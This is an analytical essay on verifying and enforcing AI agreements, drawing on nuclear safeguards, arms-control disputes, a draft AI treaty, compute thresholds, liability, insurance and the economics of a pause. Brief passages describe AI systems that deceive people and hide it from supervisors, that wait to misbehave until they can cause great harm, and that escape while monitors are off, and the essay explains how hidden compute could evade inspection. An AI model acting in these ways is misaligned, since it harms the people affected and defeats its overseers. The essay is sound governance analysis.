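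The significant quantity of 8 kg for plutonium is a convention. It allows for losses during manufacture, but the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg, and later designs can use less. The figure sets how much diverted plutonium inspectors must be able to detect, but a country that diverts 3 kg still breaks its agreement.

Inspectors also choose how likely they want to be to catch a diversion, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%. Suppose a store holds N containers and a country would have to empty D of them to get a significant quantity. If inspectors accept a chance β of missing this, the number of containers they need to check is about

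**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

A country with 100 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each would have to empty four to take 8 kg. Inspectors would need to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, 16 for a 50% chance and 6 for a 20% chance. The country could make this harder to detect by taking 80 grams from every container instead. No container would be empty, so inspectors would need precise measurements to notice the loss.

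### Missing plutonium or measurement error

Inspectors cannot simply count containers at plants that process powders and liquids. They compare the plant's records with measurements of what is there. The "material unaccounted for" is

**starting stock + additions − removals − ending stock**

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 50 kg, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 46 kg. It cannot account for 14 kg, nearly two significant quantities. But the IAEA expects measurement error at this kind of plant to have a standard deviation of about 1%, which is 8 kg here. The error would therefore exceed 8 kg in about one year in three.

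The agency therefore tests whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain. It sets the false alarm rate in advance, generally at a low level such as 1%. The table shows the choice for this plant, assuming errors follow a normal distribution.

| Gap that raises an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Chance of detecting a loss of 29 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
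| 16 kg | 2.3% | 16% | 95% |
| 18.6 kg | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 24 kg | 0.1% | 2% | 73% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, a gap of 14 kg raises no alarm, and this test would miss the loss of one significant quantity 91% of the time. Catching that loss 90% of the time would require a measurement error of no more than about 2.2 kg. Because this error grows with the amount of material a plant handles while the significant quantity stays fixed, the plant could handle only about 220 kg a year.

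A 14 kg gap does not justify much suspicion. Such a gap is about 3.5 times as likely if someone took 8 kg as if nobody took anything, so an inspector who initially saw a 1% chance that someone had taken 8 kg should raise that estimate to only about 3.4%.

Checking more often helps if the errors are independent. Ignoring the stock inside the plant, a monthly check would cover about 67 kg with an error of 0.67 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would be unmistakable. If the country instead took 0.67 kg every month, inspectors who added up the twelve monthly gaps would still detect the loss about 87% of the time. But if a badly calibrated instrument shifts every measurement in the same direction, the yearly error is 8 kg again and the chance of detection falls back to 9%.

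When measurement is poor, a cheat can remove material without falsifying any records, and the shortfall can pass for measurement error. The IAEA therefore compares each plant's measurement error with the standard it expects. An AI regulator could likewise treat unusually patchy logs as a problem in themselves, without having to prove what happened in the gaps.

An alarm only starts an investigation. For example, a broken seal does not necessarily mean that someone removed nuclear material, so inspectors measure the material again. These checks work only at sites that inspectors know about. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in several countries, the International Atomic Energy Agency began in the 1990s to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole.

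### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

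In the 1970s, US governments required "adequate" verification of arms treaties. The Reagan administration demanded "effective" verification, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* described as a stricter test that gave more weight to on-site inspection. At Senate hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* described much the same test in 2011.

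Nitze's test compares lengths of time:

**time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation matters**

Suppose a country would need two years to secretly build enough missiles to matter, and its rival would notice after one year. Verification is effective if the rival can then respond within six months, but not if it needs 18 months. A country can therefore make up for weak monitoring by preparing a faster response, or by keeping forces so large that a small violation changes little.

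Applying the test takes political judgement. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, reviewed six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty that the US government had listed. These included moving missiles on their launchers instead of separating them, and refusing for ten days to let inspectors x-ray missiles leaving a factory. He judged none of the six militarily significant. Hafemeister had helped the Senate examine arms treaties and clearly favoured them, but his conclusion is hard to dispute, since the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the same treaty. In a seventh, more serious case, the Soviets had not declared 72 missiles in Eastern Europe, which the United States called a probable violation.

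Governments can also be wrong about whether a violation happened. In 1987, US agencies split three to three over whether Soviet underground tests had probably exceeded the limit in another treaty. The answer depended on a correction for geology, because the same explosion produces different seismic signals at different test sites. President Reagan sided with the agencies that saw a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 showed that the correction had been too small, and the United States dropped the charge in 1990.

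### Whether the test permits small violations

Critics worried that a test of military significance would let countries cheat as long as each violation was small. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that being unable to detect violations may itself create an incentive to cheat. Small violations can also add up, as when a country removes plutonium a little at a time.

Secretary of State James Baker answered part of this objection in 1992. He repeated Nitze's definition but added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Whether the rest of the objection holds depends on how governments use the test. The test sets the minimum that monitoring must be able to detect before a country relies on a treaty, but a government can still object to every violation it finds. For example, the United States complained about the missiles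 on launchers, and the Soviets changed their practice. However, officials who have accepted that some small violations will go undetected may also stop objecting to the small violations they find.

Countries may also disagree about which violations are significant. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, observed that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq's. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty if a breach mainly gave one country an advantage over its rival. A breach that might release an uncontrollable model would threaten everyone, so getting many countries to respond should be easier.

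### What happens after detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in "After Detection—What?" (1961) that detecting violations is not enough to deter them, because a country will still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, avoid or absorb the response. He expected economic sanctions to be hard to sustain because the injured country might not want to endanger its other policies, and people around the world would soon forget the violation.

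According to Roberts, Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which put the injured country back where it would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones that go further. Restorative measures alone are a weak deterrent. If cheating gains a country G when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and p is the chance of detection followed by a response, it expects to gain (1 − p) × G. That is positive unless detection is certain. To deter it, the other side has to add a punishment S large enough that

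**p × S > (1 − p) × G**

The penalty for a detected violation, S, has to exceed only a ninth of the gain from violating if the chance of detection is 90%, but nine times the gain if it is 10%. Iklé thought that punishing a violator would require a country to spend more on its own defence and risk a faster arms race. Its rival might doubt that it would do either.

A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia tested these ideas. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could also help direct a national missile defence. In July 1983 a US satellite spotted the huge radar, which had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site—Arms Issue Symbol*. It faced north-east, and the border in that direction was almost 3,000 miles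 away.

Nobody could deny that the Siberian radar existed, so the two sides argued about its purpose. The Soviets said it tracked objects in space. The Reagan administration called it "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty in 1984 and a definite one in 1985, as *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported. By late 1986, Soviet officials were admitting in private that it contradicted the treaty.

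The United States was right that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation but probably wrong about why the Soviets built it. American hardliners took it as evidence that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war. Drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, Michael Krepon reports in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the radar was for early warning, and that the military put it inland because building in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive. Hafemeister thought it had no military significance for shooting down American missiles.

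In 1987 the Soviets let American visitors tour the site, and in July 1988 they offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. In August, five years after the discovery, the Pentagon was still leading a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Soviets stopped construction that October and proposed turning the station into a space research centre, but the United States insisted that they destroy it.

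In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to remove the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister publicly called the radar an "open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Dismantling began in May 1990, almost seven years after the satellite detected it.

The main American leverage was a treaty Gorbachev wanted to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, which the United States would not conclude while the radar stood. The remedy was to undo the violation, although the Soviets also lost what they had spent on the building. The delay did little harm because they stopped work before the radar was finished, and a radar can be torn down. By contrast, a country that had secretly trained a powerful AI model could have copied it many times in seven years.

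### What AI inspectors could verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four parts. They have to confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. All four checks have to work. If three catch 95% of breaches and the search for hidden data centres catches 30%, a cheat will build a hidden data centre and face a 30% chance of detection.

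One proposal for strengthening the weakest check combines six largely independent layers of evidence. One layer uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of revealing a hidden data centre, all six together would have an 88% chance. But a determined country could probably get around the chip and device layers until researchers solve several technical problems. The other three would together have a 66% chance, or less if the country employed only people it could trust to stay silent, because whistleblowing and interviews would then fail together.

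An inspected country might also refuse access, leaving the inspectors with no clear finding. Baker and colleagues suggest that others could presume a serious violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The second option seems safer because a refusal is easy to prove but may have an innocent cause. In 1990, for example, the Soviets refused x-rays for ten days because they objected to American procedures, then allowed the x-rays once the procedures changed.

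Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are fairly optimistic about what countries could check soon if they were willing to open their data centres. Using existing technology, inspectors could count chips and install cameras on site. Confirming what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is for a data centre to account for enough of its chips' working time that too little remains for a forbidden training run. Most of the technical methods they describe would take years to develop, and better ways of spreading training across many small sites could defeat some of them.

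### How a draft AI treaty handles suspected breaches

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from a new international agency, and smaller runs would not need to be reported. The authors, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describe these numbers as guesses that need more study.

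A country that suspects another of a breach can ask about it. The suspected country must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the agency's 15-member council can order an inspection by majority vote, and the inspectors must get access within 24 hours. Until then, they can watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. Neither the suspected country nor any great power can veto the inspection, although the suspected country must approve the inspectors.

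The draft also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. This avoids the kind of argument about purpose that prolonged the Krasnoyarsk dispute. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

The draft is much looser about who may use force. A country with "credible evidence" that another is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty may sabotage the work or attack its data centres. This should be a last resort, but in an emergency the country need not try sanctions first, and the council reviews the attack only after it has begun. The draft does not define credible evidence. By the rule q > A / (A + M), if a mistaken attack were a hundredth as harmful as letting superintelligence appear, a 1% chance of a violation would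 be enough to justify attacking. But an attack on a nuclear-armed country could cause a catastrophe, so the draft's evidence threshold should be much more precise.

### What a significant quantity of computing would be

The closest equivalent for AI would be the smallest amount of undeclared computing with which someone might be able to train a dangerous model. The draft treaty's limit, for example, is 10^24 operations. The treaty's standard chip, Nvidia's H100, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a training run would reach the limit in about 700,000 chip-hours.

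A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99%. The plutonium plant has the same problem, since a fixed significant quantity becomes harder to find as the plant grows. Computing is harder to account for in one respect, because a diversion leaves no missing material to look for later.

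Inspectors would also have much less time. A hidden data centre with 10,000 chips could finish the run in about three days, and one with 1,000 chips in about a month. A country that first asked for an explanation under the draft treaty might wait five days for an answer. Daley points out that if monitors detect a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide information but no warning. Such monitoring would fail Nitze's test even if it caught every breach.

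A fixed limit also becomes less useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The compute line in SB 53 already misses some leading models for this reason. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

**starting amount / g^t**

The table shows what would happen to a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today.

| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
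|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

In the last case, developers could train the model after three years without having to report the run. Small groups of chips would also start to matter. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s largely unmonitored because they would need about five years for a run of 10^24 operations. If the computation needed fell sixfold each year, then two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about seven weeks.

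Nuclear inspectors have had a much easier task. Better designs have lowered the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, but the physics of a chain reaction limits how far that amount can fall, and the IAEA has kept the same 8 kg figure for decades.

To keep the draft treaty's limits up to date, the agency would test models that countries had trained legally and check whether the limits were still low enough. Its director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the council would have to agree to keep them lower for more than 30 days. The draft would also ban research into more efficient training. This would slow the decline in the computing power that training requires, but it would also restrict a great deal of ordinary computer science.

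None of this works well against a country that finds a better training method and keeps it secret. The agency would test only the models it knew about, so it would still think that 10^22 operations were harmless. To guard against unknown methods, it would have to set the limits well below what known methods require, and would then have to inspect many more harmless projects.

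## Why penalties fail when the harm cannot be undone

The Soviet Union undid its breach by tearing down the Krasnoyarsk radar, but nobody could revive people killed by an epidemic that an AI model helped to start. Such harm is irreversible, meaning that no later payment, repair or change of policy can undo it. The threat of a fine might still prevent it, but only if developers expect to pay. Becker's condition, p × F > G, depends on the assumptions that the developer can afford the sanction F and that someone will be there to collect it.

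### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. Liability beyond what they own deters them no more than a fine they cannot pay. In his model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society does best when the party minimises

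**x + p(x) × harm**

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But if the harm exceeds its assets, a party that cares only about the average outcome minimises

**x + p(x) × assets**

Here is an invented example of a developer with $10 billion in assets and a model that could cause $100 billion of harm.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the developer |
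|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Basic | $50 million | 1% | $1.05 billion | $150 million |
| Thorough | $400 million | 0.5% | $900 million | $450 million |

Thorough care is best for society, but the developer chooses basic care because it saves $300 million. A developer with only $2 billion would take no care. Doubling the damages would change neither decision. The developer is also too willing to build the model, since it will go ahead for any expected profit above $150 million, while the expected loss to society is $1.05 billion. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

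The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a party pay only if it took less than proper care. Because thorough care removes the liability, a developer in the example would take thorough care once its assets exceeded about $35 billion, compared with about $70 billion under strict liability. But a court can apply the rule well only if it knows what proper care is, and nobody has settled that for the most advanced AI systems.

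### When no court can collect

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In some, the courts would still work but the developer would be bankrupt, and in others the legal system would have stopped functioning. After human extinction there would be nobody left to sue, as he points out in a summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The people who run a company have some reason to be careful because they would suffer too, but if they think only of themselves, they count only a tiny share of everyone's loss.

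A penalty can also fail to deter a developer that expects to win or lose everything. Consider a company that has a 20% chance of becoming worth $100 billion if it keeps its safety promises and a 40% chance if it breaks them. Otherwise it fails and cannot pay a fine. Keeping the promises is worth $20 billion on average, and breaking them is worth 40% of whatever remains after the fine. To deter the company, a fine would have to exceed $50 billion even if it were certain to be imposed whenever the company broke its promises and succeeded. If the chance of a sanction were below 50%, no fine the company could pay would be large enough.

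### Whether to rely on liability or on rules in advance

The alternative to making developers pay for harm is to regulate what they do beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that determine which works better. The last two columns of the table apply them to catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

| Factor | Favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
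| Who knows more about the risk | Liability | Moderately |
| Whether the party could pay for the harm | Regulation | Very strongly |
| Whether the party would face a lawsuit | Regulation | Moderately |
| Administrative costs | Liability | Weakly |

Developers know their own models better than any regulator does. Regulators are also slow, and Lawfare describes how a technology may have changed by the time an agency understands it and writes a rule. But developers can misjudge their models, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A government may also know more than a developer about biological weapons or foreign hackers, and audits and mandatory reports can give it some of the developer's knowledge.

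A developer's liability stops at its assets. This limit matters little for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that costs its users a few million dollars, but it becomes the most important factor in a catastrophe, where the harm could be a hundred times larger than those assets.

Lawsuits are more likely when victims can tell who harmed them. Weil expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system, which is probably true of a cyberattack that leaves logs. It is less likely for an epidemic, where investigators might never learn which chatbot had helped the culprits, or whether any had. Developers can also contribute to harm without being liable for it. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous, but no court would hold Meta liable.

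Liability costs little to administer when nothing goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But there are only a few leading developers to inspect, so relying on liability instead would save little compared with the harm at stake.

An earlier companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows how the factors combine in an example where each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and must require everyone to spend the same amount on care. If the regulator relies on this rule alone, the best amount to require is $86.12.

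| Party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better of the two used alone | Best requirement if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, using both regulation and liability is better than using either alone. The regulator can ask for less because the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous parties do more than the regulator requires. In the bottom row, liability is too weak to add anything. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but liability was already useless when the worst accident cost less than twice a party's assets. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than that relative to the responsible party's assets. Shavell also showed that regulation has a further advantage if parties underestimate the danger.

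Liability therefore suits the ordinary harms of AI, while rules set in advance suit the catastrophic ones. But a developer that follows those rules pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may build dangerous models too often.

### Punishing the risk instead of the harm

A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe can often afford to pay the expected harm in advance. For the $10 billion developer, basic care leaves a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm, or $1 billion in expected harm. If it had to pay the expected harm in advance, basic care would cost it a total of $1.05 billion and thorough care $900 million. These totals equal the costs to society, so the developer would choose thorough care, which even the developer with $2 billion could afford.

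A regulator can do this by fining a breach that created a risk, whether or not an accident followed, but it must still catch the breach. Taking basic instead of thorough care saves $350 million, so if the chance of a sanction is 10%, the fine has to exceed $3.5 billion to deter the breach. Only the larger of the two developers could pay that.

Courts normally need a victim before they can act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes using near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, to cover the catastrophe that didn't happen:

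**total damages = actual harm + r × U**

Here r is the chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that the developer accepted when it deployed the system, and U is the average harm such a catastrophe would do. Weil imagines an AI system recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug. It deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. If the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it adds $2 billion to the damages, or $20 million per patient.

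The economist Robin Hanson made a similar proposal earlier in *Foom Liability*, whose title refers to a sudden, runaway rise in an AI system's abilities. He would apply strict liability to near misses and charge more for closer ones. His formula is

**damages = (a + H) × k^N**

where H is the harm, a is a fixed amount, k is a multiplier greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement, theft and negligent monitoring by the owner. If H and a are both $10 million and k is 2, four signs bring damages of $320 million and all eight bring $5.12 billion. A jury would only have to count the signs, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But whoever chooses k has to make that estimate indirectly.

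### Problems with near-miss damages

Weil's drug-trial example starts from an accident that has already happened. A developer deciding whether to deploy a system doesn't know whether one will. If there is only a 10% chance of a small accident followed by a successful lawsuit, an award of $2 billion costs the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. To close the gap, the punitive part has to be

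**r × U / m**

where m is the chance of a successful near-miss claim. That is $20 billion here, and a developer with $10 billion could not pay it. Near-miss damages therefore give the right incentive only if small accidents are common enough, relative to catastrophes, to keep the award within the developer's means.

Weil conceded to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his framework would not work well if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe. An AI system that waited to misbehave until it could do serious damage would give no warning. One reader worried that a developer might gain control of the future before a court could finish a case against it.

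Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the drug trial, a company could block the system from contacting patients without reducing its tendency to deceive people. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This removes the reward for fixes that prevent only the small harm, but the jury has to estimate another quantity.

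The value of r is hard to estimate. If a jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award in Weil's example would drop to $200 million, and at 2% it would rise to $20 billion. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of it, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed.

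This argument is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often use a much rougher estimate. If a precaution costs $400 million and halves the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the precaution is worth requiring whenever the original chance is above 0.08%. Two experts who put that chance at 0.2% and 2% would both require the precaution, even though their estimates of the damages would differ tenfold. A jury that has just heard about injured patients may also overestimate how dangerous the system looked beforehand.

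US law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are many times the actual harm. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make these changes but that legislation is more likely to achieve them.

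Weil wrote his article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who by his account want tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. He has a good case for ordinary harms, but Shavell's factors support his opponents on catastrophes, since near-miss damages depend on a run of small accidents that may never happen.

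### Insurance and licensing

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Few companies that could owe more than they own would buy full cover voluntarily. As Shavell explained, if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay.

The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can check the developer's precautions. If it can, the $10 billion developer would pay a fair premium for full cover of $1 billion with basic care or $500 million with thorough care, so thorough care is cheaper overall. If it can't, the premium is the same whatever care the developer takes, so the developer saves money by taking none. The chance of an accident then rises to 2%, double what it was without insurance. The abstract of *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability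 Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the same warning. To check precautions, insurers would need much the same access to a developer's tests and logs as a regulator would.

Weil would require insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model without persuading an insurer to cover it or raising enough capital to insure itself. This would bring in a more cautious decision-maker, although no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss. A reply to Hanson on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author first thought Hanson's plan amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to prefer it to a pause.

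Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for AI companies to jointly pay any damages that one of them could not, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Each company would then have a reason to press its rivals to be careful, since it might have to pay for their accidents. A formula could estimate riskiness from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue, but these mostly measure size. Unless the formula also reflected precautions, a company would gain little by improving its own. Weil estimated that spreading liability among several parties would increase the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten, which limits how much sharing could help.

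Requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of assets is simpler but cruder. Shavell noted that a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage while its expected harm was only about $100,000. A rule demanding millions in assets would shut out owners who could easily pay for the harm they were expected to cause. In AI, such a rule would favour the largest companies, whether or not they were the safest.

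Under licensing, a regulator decides in advance whether a developer may train or release a model.

| Method | Who estimates the risk | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | A jury | After a small accident | There may be no small accident first |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | Before training or release | Insurers cannot cover the largest losses |
| Licensing | A regulator | Before training or release | The regulator may not know what to require |

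Licensing is the only one of the three that does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. Weil doubts that regulators could make it work, because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no set of rules would guarantee safety. This objection is strong against a licence that promises safety but weaker against one that requires specific precautions. A regulator that did not know what would make a model safe could also refuse the licence.

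The methods can also be combined. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear power companies to buy insurance up to a limit and left the public to bear larger losses, while regulators set safety rules. Weil rejects this approach for AI because the cap frees developers from responsibility for the worst outcomes. But a judgment-proof developer would not pay for most of those losses anyway, so a cap would weaken deterrence only slightly unless it were set below the developer's combined assets and insurance.

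### Why a harmless breach can be grave

If a sanction has to reflect the risk a developer took, the severity threshold has to reflect it too. A simple measure of severity is

**actual harm + increase in the chance of a catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe**

When harm is irreversible, the expected harm from a breach can be large even if the breach has done no damage. A regulator might, for example, call a breach minor if its severity is below $1 million. If the catastrophe at risk would cost $1 trillion, a minor breach is one that raises its probability by less than one in a million. A lapse that raised it by one in 100,000 would have a severity of $10 million, even though it would almost certainly do no damage.

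Nobody can measure such small probabilities for AI, so the regulator would have to sort breaches by type. None of the breaches below has caused damage yet.

| Breach | What it could lead to | Minor? |
|---|---|---|
| An incident report on the wrong form | A short delay | Yes |
| A test three days late on a model far below the dangerous level | Very little | Yes |
| The same delay on a model close to that level | Use of a dangerous model without safeguards | No |
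| A monitor off for a weekend while a Critical model trains | An escape that nobody notices | No |
| Poor security that lets a thief copy a model's weights | Permanent loss of control over who uses the model | No |

The case for tolerance therefore applies to fewer breaches than it would if severity were measured by the damage done. It still applies to paperwork breaches, and to lapses where another working safeguard would have stopped the harm. The developer should have to show that the other safeguard was working and did not share the same weakness. A breach can also stop being minor even if the developer's conduct doesn't change, because a three-day delay matters more as models approach a dangerous level of capability.

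California's SB 53 mostly bases reporting on harm that has already occurred rather than on risk. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only once someone has died or been injured, even though such a theft could be among the most serious events on the list if judged by risk.

Measuring severity by risk gives honest developers reason to fear ruinous fines for trivial mistakes, because an enforcer can speculate about how almost any lapse might lead to a catastrophe. Publishing the severity categories in advance would limit this problem, as would requiring the enforcer to explain how the breach could have led to the harm. However serious the possible consequences, the enforcer must also still prove that the breach happened, for example that someone switched off a monitor.

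## When to step in before the evidence is complete

Proving that someone switched off a monitor can take months, and the model may keep training in the meantime. An enforcer that suspects a serious breach therefore has to decide when to act as well as whether to. It can wait and learn more, impose a provisional measure such as a temporary pause, or go straight to a sanction.

### Why a reversible choice is worth more

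If one choice is irreversible and better information is on its way, the reversible choice has extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it lets people use that information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached this conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they studied when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. Claude Henry reached much the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

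Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which it could never take back. The model would bring benefits of b this year and B in later years, but there is a chance q that it is dangerous and would cause harm H after this year. By next year, tests will show whether it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth

**b + B − q × H**

Waiting gives up b, but the developer can then publish only if the model is safe. Waiting is therefore worth

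**(1 − q) × B**

and it is the better choice when

**q × (H − B) > b**

If b is 10, B is 90, q is 10% and H is 500, waiting is worth 81, publishing now is worth 50 and never publishing is worth nothing. Someone who ignored the option to wait would publish now. If the developer waited a year and learned nothing, it would publish anyway and gain 40, so the chance to use the test results is worth 41. Economists call this value the option value (Arrow and Fisher's term was quasi-option value). Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain harm with its average, here a certain loss of 50, choose the irreversible action too often.

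This result depends on learning something during the pause. If the tests would catch only a share s of dangerous models, the option value falls to s × 41. Waiting loses 10, so it is worthwhile only if s is above about 24%. A pause during which nobody investigates only postpones the same gamble. Some facts about a model may also be discoverable only by training or running it, in which case a complete halt would block the information meant to justify the halt.

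The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the rule does not always hold. When people choose how much to do, rather than all or nothing, the prospect of better information can justify taking more of the irreversible action now.

### How large the harm must be to justify a pause

An enforcer that suspects a breach faces the same choice month by month. Let q be the probability that a serious breach is under way, h the chance each month that such a breach causes irreversible harm, H the size of that harm, and c the monthly cost of a pause. If the pause removes the danger while it lasts, it is justified when

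**q × h × H > c**

If there is a 30% chance of a serious breach, and such a breach has a 2% chance a month of causing irreversible harm, each month of inaction carries a 0.6% chance of that harm. A pause that does 1 unit of harm a month is then worthwhile once the irreversible harm exceeds 1 / 0.006, or about 167 units. In the next table, one number changes at a time.

| Change | Harm above which a pause is justified |
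|---|---|
| None | 167 |
| Chance of a serious breach is 10% | 500 |
| Chance of a serious breach is 60% | 83 |
| Monthly chance of harm is 0.5% | 667 |
| Monthly chance of harm is 5% | 67 |
| Pause costs 3 units a month | 500 |
| Pause costs 0.2 units a month | 33 |
| Pause prevents only half of the danger | 333 |

The last row matters for breaches whose damage is already on its way. If a thief has copied a model's weights, pausing the developer's training does little to prevent harm from the stolen copy.

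The same condition shows how long a pause should last. If the harm would be 400 units, a pause is worthwhile as long as the chance of a breach is above 12.5%. Suppose that, if there is a breach, investigators have a 50% chance of finding it each month. Starting from 30%, one month without a finding lowers the probability of a breach to about 18% and a second lowers it to about 10%, so the enforcer should lift the pause after two months. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the threshold is 5%, and the pause should last four months. This assumes that the investigation could continue after the pause ended. If it could not, a longer pause might be worthwhile to let investigators learn more.

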